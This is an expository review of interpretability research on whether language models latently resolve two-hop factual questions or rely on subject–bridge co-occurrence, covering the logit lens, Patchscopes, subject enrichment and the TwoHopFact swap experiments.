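# Bridge-entity readouts in multi-hop factual recall and the co-occurrence explanation

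## Two-hop questions, readouts and the competing explanations

A two-hop question takes two facts to answer, the first of which supplies the subject of the second. The usual example in research on language models is the unfinished sentence "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". A person would complete it by recalling that Stevie Wonder sings "Superstition" and then that his mother is Lula. Language models complete some such sentences correctly without first writing the singer's name, but researchers who translate the models' internal states into words often find his name there.

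Researchers disagree about what this finding means. The model may be reasoning in two steps, as a person would. Or "Stevie Wonder" may just appear near "Superstition" on so many web pages that the song's title brings up his name regardless of the question.

The dispute has practical consequences for model editing, which corrects single facts inside a trained model (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024, *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*). If the model answers by combining separately stored facts, correcting one of them can change every answer that depends on it. If it also stores the combined facts, editing the basic ones will never be enough. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, add the safety concern that reasoning a model does not write out is harder to monitor.

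### The parts of a two-hop question

In the "Superstition" paper, Yang and colleagues write each fact as a triplet of an entity, a relation and a second entity. The example consists of (Superstition, singer, Stevie Wonder) and (Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula), or in general (e1, r1, e2) and (e2, r2, e3). The song is the subject, e1. Stevie Wonder is called the bridge entity, e2, because he links the two facts, and Lula is the answer, e3. The relations behave like functions, with r1(e1) = e2 and r2(e2) = e3, so the whole question is r2(r1(e1)). This requires each relation to have a single value, or one far better known than the rest, and the dataset builders choose their facts accordingly. Other papers use the same letters but may call the subject the "head entity" or "source entity".

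The phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" describes the bridge entity, Stevie Wonder, without naming him. Replacing the phrase with his name gives a one-hop question, "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", which has the same answer but requires only one fact.

In this literature, latent reasoning means that a model recalls and combines the facts internally, without writing out the intermediate step. In chain of thought, the model writes that step before it answers, for example "The singer of 'Superstition' is Stevie Wonder", where Stevie Wonder is the bridge entity. Because latent reasoning leaves the bridge entity unwritten, researchers have to look for it in the model's hidden states.

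### Hidden states and the logit lens

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. LLaMA 2 7B, an open Meta model that recurs in these experiments, has 32 layers, and LLaMA 3 70B has 80. Within each layer, an attention step carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward step (the MLP) transforms each vector on its own. The vector for one token after one layer is called a hidden state. A 32-layer model that processes a twelve-token question therefore produces 384 hidden states, and a study of bridge entities has to choose which tokens and layers to examine.

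After the last layer the model converts the hidden state of the final token into a prediction of the next token. The logit lens, a readout that dates from 2020, performs the same conversion on a hidden state from an earlier layer:

p = softmax(LayerNorm(h) · W_U)

Here h is the hidden state, and LayerNorm rescales it as the model would rescale its final hidden state. W_U is the model's output matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary, so the product gives one score per token. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities. The method may work on intermediate layers because each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the hidden states at all layers in roughly the same coordinates.

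To measure how strongly a model recalls the bridge entity, Yang and colleagues take the hidden state at the last token of the description ("the singer of 'Superstition'"), apply the formula, and record the log probability of the first token of the bridge entity's name. They leave out a bias term because it often reflects how common a token is overall, which is unrelated to recall.

This score covers only the first token of a name, so it cannot distinguish "Stevie Wonder" from "Stevie Nicks". It is also less reliable in early layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens fails to produce plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT-Neo. Even where the logit lens seems to work, its output is hard to interpret, because an early layer may represent a feature differently from the last layer, for which the output matrix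 is made. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer. Failing to find the bridge entity with the logit lens is therefore poor evidence that the entity is absent. Yang and colleagues concede these limits but reply that they want to study the model's internal dynamics as they are, which does not require accurate predictions from early layers. This is reasonable for their design, because they compare the same score at the same layer under two different prompts, so any distortion that affects both prompts equally cancels out.

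A subtler difficulty is that the output matrix is meant to predict the next token. A high score for "Stevie" at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" could mean that the model represents who the singer is, or only that text about this song tends to continue with his name. Yang and colleagues checked their score on LLaMA 2 7B by placing a comma after the description, where the name would be a natural continuation ("the singer of 'Superstition', Stevie Wonder"). In most of the middle and late layers, an intervention that raised the score also tended to make the model more likely to produce the name after the comma. This links the score to the name but doesn't show that the model represents who the singer is, because a name that merely tends to follow a song title would pass the same check.

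### Patchscopes

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) uses the model itself to put a hidden state into words. The method uses a source prompt that contains the state and a target prompt designed to draw out its content.

1. Run the model on the source prompt, say the "Superstition" question, and record the hidden state h of one token after one layer.
2. Optionally pass h through a mapping f. In its simplest form f is the identity, which leaves h as it is.
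3. Run the model on the target prompt up to a chosen layer.
4. At that layer, overwrite the hidden state of a placeholder token in the target prompt with f(h), let the computation run on, and read the text that the model generates.

The logit lens is a special case of this scheme in which f is the identity and the destination is the model's last layer. Patchscopes adds further computation between the hidden state and the words, which lets it produce whole phrases instead of a single token. One example shows the gain in early layers, where Ghandeharioun and colleagues find that vocabulary projection, the family of methods that includes the logit lens, mostly fails. From the state at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales", the chat model Vicuna 13B generates a description of a country in the United Kingdom when the state comes from layer 1 or 2, of the title of the wife of the Prince of Wales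 when it comes from layer 5, and of Diana herself when it comes from layer 6.

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) apply the method to two-hop questions. Their target prompt, taken from the original paper, lists Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, each with a short description, and ends in the placeholder "x". A model that continues the pattern will name and describe whatever entity is represented at "x". They record the state of a token at each source layer, patch it into every target layer in turn, and sample three texts per patch. If any of these texts is about the bridge entity, they count that entity as encoded at that source layer.

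This rule is generous, since a single hit among about 96 texts per source layer suffices on a 32-layer model. Biran and colleagues regard their figures as lower bounds because a readout can miss an entity that is present, but this reasoning does not account for false hits. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Layer-Order Inversion* that texts generated from shallow layers are noisy and can match an entity of interest by accident. They filter the texts by sentence similarity and report results with and without the filter.

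Patchscopes has another weakness, which bears directly on the co-occurrence dispute. After the patch, no more information can come from the source prompt, but the model can still add its own knowledge. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that this later computation may add information, and that a result therefore shows only that the content can be decoded from the state with the computation's help. Suppose a hidden state held only the identity of "Superstition". Given a prompt that calls for descriptions, the model could still look up the singer after the patch and write that "Superstition" is a song by Stevie Wonder. Whether this is scored as a successful readout depends on whether the bridge entity's name counts anywhere in the text or only in the place of the entity described.

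Late target layers cause a smaller problem, because the placeholder "x" has already left traces in the layers below, and later tokens of the generated text can draw on them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suspect this is why the descriptions in their tests improved over the first five layers and then slowly got worse.

### Three ways to get a bridge readout

If the readout is sound and the state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" yields Stevie Wonder, at least three accounts of what the model does internally fit that observation.

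On the resolution account, the model combines "singer" with "Superstition" to get Stevie Wonder, then uses that result to find his mother. Biran and colleagues start from a hypothesis of this type, in which the model uses the same mechanism to retrieve a fact at each hop. On this hypothesis, the readout detects the result of the first hop before the second hop uses it.

On the association account, the title "Superstition" is enough to call up "Stevie Wonder", because the model learned a subject-bridge association in training. The word "singer" contributes nothing, so "Stevie Wonder" could be read out just as easily after "the year of 'Superstition'" or "a critic of 'Superstition'". This is a real concern because a model fills in many attributes of a familiar name while processing it, whether or not a question is attached.

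The shortcut account concerns how the model reaches the answer. On this account, the bridge entity is readable, for whatever reason, but the model does not use it and instead goes from subject to answer over a learned direct link. Biran and colleagues note at the outset that a model could treat the two hops as one relation and never need to recall the bridge entity. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) classifies such direct links between the first and last entities as factual shortcuts. In their paper on shortcuts, Yang and colleagues distinguish these from the relation-answer shortcut, in which the model guesses from the wording alone. For example, a model asked to complete "... were hosted in the country of" may do well by answering "United States" whatever came before.

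A second example from that paper shows how the explanations differ. The model has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge entity is 1984 and the answer is the United States. A model might work out the year and then the host. It might bring up 1984 because short biographies of Johansson open with her birth year, in which case it would also do so if the question were about her films. And it might answer "United States" because Johansson and the country are often mentioned together, with 1984 readable in some middle layer but not used to produce the answer.

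The resolution and association accounts differ on where the readable name came from, and the shortcut account differs from both on how the model produces the answer. A model could resolve the first relation and still take its answer from a shortcut, or it could retrieve the bridge entity by association and then use it in the second hop. Several routes may even operate in the same forward pass. Yang and colleagues expect this, and describe possible pathways ranging from shallow matching of co-occurring words to genuine multi-hop reasoning. They look for one such pathway without claiming that it determines the output.

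### Two kinds of co-occurrence

"Co-occurrence" in this debate refers to two different confounds. Controlling for one leaves the other in place, but papers that do so can appear to have dealt with both. Subject-answer co-occurrence, such as Scarlett Johansson appearing with the United States, can lead a model to the right answer without any use of the bridge entity. Subject-bridge co-occurrence, such as Scarlett Johansson appearing with 1984, can produce a bridge readout even when the model doesn't use the relation.

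The filters in the two best-known datasets test for shortcuts to the answer, but not for a direct link between the subject and the bridge entity. In their shortcut paper, Yang and colleagues discard questions whose subject and answer appear together in a large collection of training documents. A correct answer to one of the remaining questions is much harder to attribute to a direct link between subject and answer, but the subject and bridge entity may still appear together in any number of documents. Biran and colleagues instead discard any question that the model still answers correctly when part of it is removed. In their example, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. If the model also answers Yoko Ono after "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", they discard the question. A question like this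 can pass both filters even if the word "Imagine" alone is enough to make "John Lennon" readable.

Adding the missing filter, which would discard every question whose subject and bridge entity share a document, would leave hardly any questions. A test of two-hop reasoning only makes sense where the model can recall both facts, and experimenters select questions on that basis. The model normally learns the first fact from text in which the subject and bridge entity appear together, so the filter would remove the facts it has learned along with the confound. For example, it can recall that Stevie Wonder sings "Superstition" because it has processed text containing both names. Yang and colleagues observed this kind of learning in OLMo 7B, whose training data are public in full and in order. In the case they chart, the model begins to answer the two one-hop questions after many training steps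 in which it repeatedly encounters the subject with the bridge entity, and the bridge entity with the answer. It gives the correct two-hop answer only later.

The choice of questions therefore can't provide the control. The resolution and association accounts differ in whether the readout should depend on the relation. If the model resolves "the singer of 'Superstition'", then "Stevie Wonder" should be readable after that phrase and much less so after a phrase that links the same song to somebody else. If the title alone produces the readout, changing the relation should make no difference.

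An intermediate possibility is that the word "singer" raises the scores of singers in general, while the title raises the scores of everyone connected with the song. Stevie Wonder would then score highest because both effects apply to him, even if the model had not connected the two. A stricter test needs a matched distractor, an entity that the question does not ask for but that is of the same type as the bridge entity and as strongly associated with the subject. For "the director of Inception", a fair candidate is the film's star, Leonardo DiCaprio, who also works in film and whose name appears with the title about as often as Christopher Nolan's. A readout that favours Nolan after "director" and DiCaprio after "star" would be hard to explain by association alone, and adding a general preference for film people would not explain it either.

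### Why word order matters

A readout cannot depend on the relation if it is taken at a token that comes before the relation in the question. The models in these experiments use a mask that blocks attention to later tokens, so a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Liu and colleagues rely on this when they note that a signal at the last token of a question cannot influence the tokens before it.

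In the question "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the subject is Mozart, the bridge entity is his mother, Anna Maria, and the answer is Leopold. The relation can affect the model's states only from the word "mother" onwards, so the states at "Mozart" are identical to those in "Mozart's sister's spouse is" and "Mozart's librettist's birthplace is". If a readout at "Mozart" yields "Anna Maria", the name came from the association between Mozart and his mother, and refining the readout cannot change that.

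In "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the model processes "singer" before it reaches the song title. Its state at the title can therefore reflect the singer relation, but whether it does is an empirical question.

The same reasoning applies to the second relation. In a prompt like "The singer of 'Superstition' was born in the city of", the words about birth come after the title, so if the singer's birthplace were readable at the title, it could not be a response to the question.

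When a prompt puts the subject before the relation, a bridge entity decoded at the subject does not show whether the model resolved the first hop, because the model has not yet read the relation. The dataset behind the "Superstition" example contains both word orders, with prompts that use "the singer of" a song and prompts such as "Retta's undergrad university has its headquarters in the city of". Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by reading at the end of the description. In the Retta prompt, that is at "university", after the relation. Biran and colleagues read at the last token of the subject, but in their prompts that token also ends the description, so the relation precedes it. Liu and colleagues also read at the last token of the subject, but their benchmark has several natural phrasings for each question, so the problem applies to any phrasing that puts the subject first.

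The methods in all three papers can also take readouts at later positions, and the last two papers do so at the final token of the prompt. The state there can draw on the complete question, but it can equally draw on a name that the subject alone evoked a few tokens earlier and that attention carried forward. A late readout therefore removes the logical obstacle without ruling out the association account. Subject-first wording is still useful as a control, because a readout at "Mozart" measures what the name evokes before the model has read the relation, and a second readout at "mother" shows how much the relation adds.

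### What each account predicts

Three interventions recur in the experiments. A subject swap changes the song, for instance from "Superstition" to "Thriller", and a relation swap changes the link, for instance from "the singer of" to "a plagiarist of". After either swap, the prompt no longer describes Stevie Wonder, and the experimenter checks whether his name has become less readable. A bridge swap keeps the prompt but replaces the model's internal representation of Stevie Wonder with that of another person, such as Michael Jackson. The experimenter then checks whether the answer changes from Stevie Wonder's mother to Michael Jackson's.

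The subject swap is the least useful of the three for settling this dispute, because every account predicts the same result. The relation swap distinguishes resolution from association if the readout is taken at or after the relation. The bridge swap tests whether the answer depends on the bridge entity, but doesn't show how the model came to represent that entity.

| Account | Subject swap: bridge readout | Relation swap: bridge readout | Bridge swap: answer |
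|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution: the model works out the first relation and uses the result | Weakens | Weakens | Changes to fit the new bridge entity |
| Association: the subject's name calls up the bridge entity whatever the relation | Weakens | Stays about the same | No firm prediction; changes if later layers use the name, however it arose |
| Shortcut: the bridge entity is readable, but the answer comes from a direct subject-answer link | Weakens | No firm prediction; depends on why the bridge entity is readable | Stays the same |

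## What a subject's name makes readable without any question

On the association account, the model recalls "Stevie Wonder" when it reads the title "Superstition", whatever the question asks. How likely this is depends on how much a model recalls from a name in general. If we could read most of the people, places and things connected with any famous name from the hidden states at that name, finding a bridge entity among them would be unsurprising.

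### Subject enrichment and the attribute rate

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how models recall single facts. They used GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters, 48 layers) and GPT-J (6 billion parameters, 28 layers). For each model, they collected about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They took the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, projected it onto the vocabulary as the logit lens does, and inspected the highest-scoring tokens.

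In layer 40 of GPT-2, the state at "Iron Man" yields "Marvel", "Ultron", "Avenger", "Tony" and "Stark", among others. Tony Stark would be the bridge entity in a question about the father of Iron Man's alter ego, and his name is readable here without any two-hop question in the prompt. Some of the words read out this way are related to the subject but not true of it. "Sukarno", the name of Indonesia's first president, yields "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". For the ice hockey player Mark Messier, GPT-2 gives the Rangers, Canucks and Oilers, which were his teams, but also the Islanders and the Leafs, which were not. The team names appear at layer 35, while layer 25 gives mostly vaguer words such as "Jr", "senior" and "stars".

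Geva and colleagues call this build-up of related information subject enrichment. To measure it, they needed a set of related words for each subject. They retrieved 100 paragraphs per subject from the English Wikipedia and kept those with the subject's exact name in the text or in the title of the page or section, which left between 50 and 60 on average. They then split the paragraphs into tokens and removed duplicates, common words and tokens of fewer than three characters. An average of 1,154 tokens per subject remained for GPT-2 and 1,073 for GPT-J. The attribute rate is the share of a hidden state's top 50 tokens that belong to this set:

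attribute rate = |T ∩ A| / |T|

Here T is the set of top 50 tokens and A is the set of words from the Wikipedia paragraphs. Both models have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so 50 tokens drawn at random would score about 2%.

The rate at the subject's last token rises through the layers and comes close to 50% in the later ones. In the middle and upper layers, it is well above the rate at the subject's first token, at the token after the subject and at the end of the prompt. Some of the related words are already present before the first layer, in the fixed vectors (embeddings) that the model assigns to its tokens. The embedding of each name's best-scoring token reaches 19.3% on average in GPT-2 and 28.6% in GPT-J, while the average of all the embeddings in a name reaches only 4.1% and 11.5%. The layers therefore add a good deal that the name's token embeddings do not contain.

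The attribute rate measures co-occurrence, because the reference set consists of words from paragraphs that contain the subject's name. About half of the most readable words at a name also appear near that name in Wikipedia, but this doesn't show that the model has stored any of them as a fact. Generic words also raise the rate. The top tokens for the American football player Joe Montana include "career", "National" and "Award", which would fit thousands of other people. Part of the rise across layers could also come from the readout improving, since vocabulary projection is less accurate in early layers. Geva and colleagues think this can't explain the whole trend, because the rate is low at the embeddings and still rises in the last few layers, where the projection is more accurate.

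They also tested which parts of the model produce the enrichment. They set either the MLP updates or the attention updates to the last subject token to zero over ten consecutive layers, and measured the attribute rate at layer 40 of GPT-2. The rate fell by about 88% on average without the early MLP updates, and by less than 30% without the attention updates.

Some of the prompts put the relation before the subject, as in "The headquarter of WWE is in", so the relation could affect what is readable at the name. It could do so only through attention, whose effect is small. Attention also has to join the tokens of a name, so the relation can account for only part of that effect. Most of the enrichment seems to come from MLP weights that respond to the name itself.

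### The attribute that the prompt asks for

A high attribute rate does not guarantee that any particular related word ranks near the top. Geva and colleagues checked this for the most important word, the correct answer to the prompt.

They first traced how the answer reaches the end of the prompt. Blocking the final token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. They interpret this to mean that the final token receives the relation first and then uses it to extract the matching attribute from the enriched subject. For 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, the attention update to the final token ranked the answer first in at least one layer.

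In those cases, they found that the same answer had an average rank of 999.5 in the projection of the subject's hidden state. This is within the top 2% of the vocabulary but far outside the top 50, although a few very poor ranks could account for much of the average. So "Apple" may be faintly readable at "Beats Music" but still need the words "is owned by" to reach the top.

A bridge entity is the answer to a single-fact prompt of this kind, so the same figure roughly indicates how readable it would be from the subject alone. Association can make a bridge entity readable, as with "Tony" and "Stark", but enrichment does not guarantee this. The result also depends on how the experimenter scores the readout. A list of top tokens would miss a name at rank 1,000, but the log probability that Yang and colleagues use would still show whether that name became more or less likely.

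### Training-data counts and linear links

If association explains why some names are readable, names that share more training text with the subject should be easier to read from it. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They measure how often a subject and its answer must appear together in training before the model connects them by a simple rule, rather than what a logit lens reads out.

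For each relation, such as the instrument that a musician plays, they approximate the model's computation from subject to answer with a single matrix W and a fixed offset b:

o ≈ W · s + b

The vector s is the subject's hidden state in a middle layer, and o is the final hidden state, from which the model predicts the answer. They estimate W and b from eight examples by averaging the model's local rate of change, and multiply W by a constant tuned for each relation. They then use the rule to edit a subject's hidden state, for example so that the model predicts "guitar" instead of "trumpet" for Miles Davis. Causality is the share of edits that produce the intended answer. When it is high, one linear rule works for nearly every subject in the relation.

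The study covers OLMo 1B, OLMo 7B and GPT-J. Merullo and colleagues started with 25 factual relations and dropped one because most of its answers were "Antarctica". For the OLMo models, they rebuilt the training batches and counted how often two names appeared in the same training sequence, the fixed-length stretch of text that a model processes at once. This took about a day on 900 processors for roughly 2 trillion tokens, and also gave them counts for eight points during training. For GPT-J, they had to count the documents that contained both names in its training collection, the Pile. Document counts run slightly high, because two names in one long document may never appear in the same sequence, but on OLMo's data the two methods agreed closely.

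Average co-occurrence within a relation correlated with causality at r = 0.82. The correlation was weaker for the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the answer alone (0.59). Causality was consistently above 0.9 once subject and answer had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo 7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo 1B. This held whether the model reached that count early or late in training. Merullo and colleagues suggest that larger models may need fewer co-occurrences, but they tested only three models.

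These thresholds do not show when a name becomes readable from the subject alone. Each rule is specific to one relation, so reading "trumpet" from "Miles Davis" requires the matrix for instruments, and choosing that matrix already specifies the question. The prompts also contain several solved examples of the relation before the subject, which can influence the subject's hidden state.

A model can also know a fact that falls below the thresholds. Given five examples, OLMo 7B names a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, although star and constellation appear together in only about 21 training sequences on average. The linear rule for that relation has a causality of just 44%. The correlation also holds for averages over whole relations and is much weaker for single pairs of names. When Merullo and colleagues used the quality of the linear rule to predict how often a given subject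 and answer appeared together, they did only marginally better than guessing the average.

Even a correlation between co-occurrence and bridge readouts couldn't settle the two-hop dispute, because the association and resolution accounts both predict that a bridge entity will be more readable when it appears with the subject in more text. The resolution account predicts this because a model learns facts from text that contains both names.

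### When co-occurrence sways the answer

A better way to separate association from knowledge of the relation is to look at cases where the two would give different answers. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, did this with GPT-J and three smaller GPT-Neo models. They tested facts from 41 relations and counted the documents in the Pile that contain both the subject and a given answer. When asked who owns Bell Labs, GPT-J ranks Google, which shares 5,167 documents with Bell Labs, above the correct answer, Nokia, which shares 1,744. It also places the film *La Promesse* in France (3,420 shared documents) instead of the correct country, Belgium (87).

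In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the wrong answer co-occurred with the subject more often than the right one did. The share was 95% for facts whose correct answers are rarest in text about the subject, partly because almost any wrong answer will be more common there than such a rare right one. A preference for answers that co-occur more often with the subject doesn't explain the other 62% of errors overall.

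Kang and Choi also tried answering the questions without a language model. They collected all the correct answers for a relation and, for each subject, chose the one that appeared in the most documents with that subject. This was right for about 60% of the facts, which matched GPT-J's accuracy when it was limited to the same candidates. The method uses the relation only to restrict the type of answer, and picks among the candidates by co-occurrence alone.

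A readout that favours Stevie Wonder over other singers could also result from answer type and co-occurrence together, without the model having identified who sings this song.

The relation between accuracy and co-occurrence held across all four model sizes and after fine-tuning (further training on facts of the same kind). It also appeared in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though Kang and Choi had to count co-occurrences in the Pile because the training data for those models is unknown. Larger models were more accurate overall, but they still did worse on facts whose subject and answer rarely appear together.

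Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to establish that co-occurrence causes a model's factual predictions. They estimated the effect from existing data instead of testing it directly by changing the training text and retraining the models. They used a diagram of assumed causes to decide which other influences to correct for. For each subject and prompt, they compared the answer that appears in the most sentences with the subject to the next most frequent one, and estimated how much being the most frequent raises an answer's chance of being the model's prediction.

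Their prompts included 194 "anti-patterns" for 35 relations, a form of relation swap that keeps the type of answer but changes the meaning. For example, "X is a product of Y" becomes "X was sold to Y". A model that relied only on the subject would give the same answer to both. In one example, the prediction for the web browser Safari changes from Apple to Boeing, which is wrong but shows that the wording had an effect. In another, the model completes "Paris is not the capital of" with "France".

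The estimated effect was 18.5 percentage points for BERT-base and 19.8 for BERT-large. It was between 14 and 17 points for four versions of a related model, ALBERT, but only 5.8 for a RoBERTa model that Elazar and colleagues trained themselves. It was 0.3 for an untrained BERT-base and 0.2 for a hypothetical model that always answers correctly, which suggests that the method doesn't find an effect where there is none. The method still assumes that the diagram leaves out no important influence, which observational data can't confirm. All the models fill in a masked word using the text on both sides of it, so the effect may differ in size in models that predict the next word.

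The average hides large differences between relations. Across 25 retrained versions of BERT, the effect was 57.7 points for a product's manufacturer and 57.6 for the country a city is the capital of, but 1.9 for a person's place of birth and practically zero for occupation. If bridge readouts follow a similar pattern, association would be a serious rival explanation for two-hop questions that begin with a product's manufacturer and a much weaker one for those that begin with a birthplace. Averaging over many types of question would hide this difference too.

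Both studies measure models' answers. They show that associations are strong enough to affect a prediction, but co-occurrence can influence an answer while leaving little trace at the subject's token. Where in the prompt the relation takes effect is a separate question.

### What the relation adds

Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025), in *Back Attention*, trace the computation token by token in LLaMA 2 7B. Their single-fact prompts have the form "Mozart's mother is", with the subject first, so the hidden state at "Mozart" can't reflect the relation. They score each neuron by how much it raises the log probability of the final answer when they add its output to the hidden state. Neurons in early layers rarely do this directly, so they score those by how strongly they activate the 300 attention neurons that matter most for the answer. Averaged over 889 prompts, the important neurons fall into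 four stages:

| Stage | Where it happens | Neurons involved | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity subject enrichment | Subject token | MLP | Activates general features of the subject |
| Entity attribute extraction | Subject token | Attention | Extracts those features, still without regard to the relation |
| Relation subject enrichment | Relation token and final token | MLP | Starts to combine the subject's features with the relation |
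| Relation attribute extraction | Relation token and final token | Attention and MLP | Produces the attribute that fits the relation |

Yu and colleagues place the knowledge that leads from an entity to its general features in roughly layers 7 to 20, and the knowledge that combines those features with a relation in layers 20 to 31. The stages at the subject token agree with what Geva and colleagues found in older models.

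Another test compares a requested name with one that is associated with the subject but not requested. For "Mozart's mother is", Yu and colleagues subtracted the score of "Leopold", his father, from the score of "Maria", his mother, at each layer. They averaged such differences over prompts whose subject and answer are both people. At the subject token, the difference stayed small in every layer. At the relation token and the final token, it rose sharply from about layer 19 or 20.

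Leopold is close to the matched distractor needed to test the co-occurrence explanation, since he is a person, a parent and closely tied to Mozart. The rise at "mother" is therefore hard to explain by the name "Mozart" alone or by a general preference for members of his family. The match is imperfect because Yu and colleagues did not count how often each parent appears with the composer. The small difference in scores at the subject token could mean either that both names are highly readable there or that neither is.

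A two-hop readout taken after the relation may therefore reflect both subject enrichment and an effect of the relation, and the attribute rate doesn't measure how much each contributes.

Yu and colleagues' two-hop results also suggest that the relation matters. They gave LLaMA 2 7B 568 questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", in which the subject, bridge entity and answer are all people, and compared three candidates. The model ranked the correct answer (Leopold) first in 52.3% of cases, the bridge entity (Maria) in 42.4%, and the person who fits the second relation to the subject (Mozart's wife, Constanze) in 5.3%. If names came up merely because they belong to people connected with Mozart, his wife should be a common error too, especially as the question ends with "spouse". The rarity of this error suggests that the model combined "Mozart" with "mother" in particular. However, Yu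 and colleagues kept only questions whose first fact the model can recall. It can therefore name Mozart's mother but may not be able to name his wife, which may partly explain the gap between the two errors.

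## Swapping the song or the relation: the Stevie Wonder experiment

Most of the evidence that a relation word changes what is readable comes from questions about single facts. Yang and colleagues looked for the same effect in two-hop questions. They changed either the song or the relation in prompts like "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" and checked whether Stevie Wonder's name became less readable. Each change made the name less readable more often than chance would predict, but association can explain more of this result than it first seems to.

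### The prompts and the recall score

Yang and colleagues built their dataset, TwoHopFact, from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It has 45,595 two-hop prompts, each paired with the one-hop prompt that names the bridge entity. The prompts fall into 52 types, such as "mother of song's singer". The smallest type (the spouse of an organisation's CEO) has 31 prompts, and the largest (the country where a video game's developer has its headquarters) has 3,761. A handwritten template for each relation turns the facts into sentences. Other researchers have since reused the dataset, including in *Through a Compressed Lens* (2025), which studies how quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely, affects factual recall.

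The experiments cover LLaMA 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Yang and colleagues define the entity recall score (EntRec) as the log probability that the logit lens gives to the first token of "Stevie Wonder". They computed it at each layer at the end of the description, where the model has processed both the relation and the song.

For the subject swap, they picked the new subject at random from the same type of question. For the relation swap, they picked one of three or four phrases prepared for each kind of description, such as "a plagiarist of" for songs. A prompt passes at a given layer if the score for Stevie Wonder is higher with the original prompt than with the altered one. If a swap had no systematic effect, about half the prompts would pass. A difference of a hundredth counts as much as a difference of ten, so the pass rate measures how often recall rises but not by how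 much.

The control in Appendix C, which puts a comma after the description, supports the score as a measure of how ready the model is to produce a name. But it doesn't test the swaps or include a wrong name for comparison. Pushing the hidden state towards "Michael" might well make "Michael" more likely after the comma too, even though Michael Jackson doesn't sing "Superstition".

### How often the true description raised recall

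The table shows the highest share of prompts that pass at any single layer and the number of question types whose own highest share exceeds 0.8. It also includes the second-hop test described below.

| Test | 7B | 13B | 70B | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject swap, peak share | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.5 |
| Relation swap, peak share | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| Second hop, peak share | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
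| Subject swap, types above 0.8 (of 52) | 18 | 25 | 34 | |
| Relation swap, types above 0.8 (of 52) | 21 | 27 | 38 | |
| Second hop, types above 0.8 (of 52) | 10 | 7 | 5 | |

With 45,595 prompts, random variation in the overall shares is only a fraction of a percentage point, so both swaps clearly have an effect. The peaks are harder to interpret. In the 7B model, the subject swap peaks at layer 31, which is the last layer because numbering starts at 0. The recall score there is the model's prediction of the next word, so 0.71 means that the model is usually more inclined to write "Stevie" after "the singer of 'Superstition'" than after "the singer of 'Thriller'". The relation swap peaks at layer 20, so the name there is at least an intermediate result, not the output.

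Yang and colleagues describe the rise from 7B to 70B as first-hop reasoning that improves with size. Larger models could also just know more of the facts, since the test includes all the prompts, whether or not the model can name the song's singer. As an illustration, if a model always passed the test on facts it knew and passed half the time on the others, a share of 0.71 would correspond to knowing 42% of the facts, and 0.78 to knowing 56%. The trend therefore doesn't require any change in how the model handles a fact it knows.

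The results vary widely between question types. Eleven of the 52 exceed 0.8 in all three models and both swaps. For questions about the president of the country with a given anthem, the subject swap gives 0.97, 0.92 and 1.00 in the three models, and the relation swap gives 0.87, 0.87 and 0.89. This type has only 38 prompts, and the paper's example of it is unusually easy because the anthem, "Azat u ankakh Artsakh", contains the name of its country, the Republic of Artsakh. The score covers only the first token of the country's name, presumably "Republic", which could refer to many countries.

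More types exceed 0.8 under the relation swap than under the subject swap, even though the relation swap has the lower overall share. Some large types may have low shares under the relation swap, or the types may peak at different layers, so that no single layer captures every peak.

### The test of the second hop

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the bridge entity once it is readable. They compared the model's next-word predictions for the two-hop prompt with its predictions for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Their consistency score is

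Consistency = −½ H(p2, p1) − ½ H(p1, p2), where H(q, p) = −Σ pᵢ log qᵢ

Here p2 and p1 are the probability distributions over the next token for the two-hop and the one-hop prompt. The score generally rises as the distributions become more alike, but it also depends on how confident they are, so two identical distributions score higher if they concentrate on a few tokens. Yang and colleagues preferred this score to accuracy because a model may be wrong about who Stevie Wonder's mother is. If it uses the same wrong belief in both prompts, it has still performed the second hop.

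At each layer, they moved the hidden state h in the direction that raises the recall score most steeply:

h′ = h + α · ∇EntRec(h)

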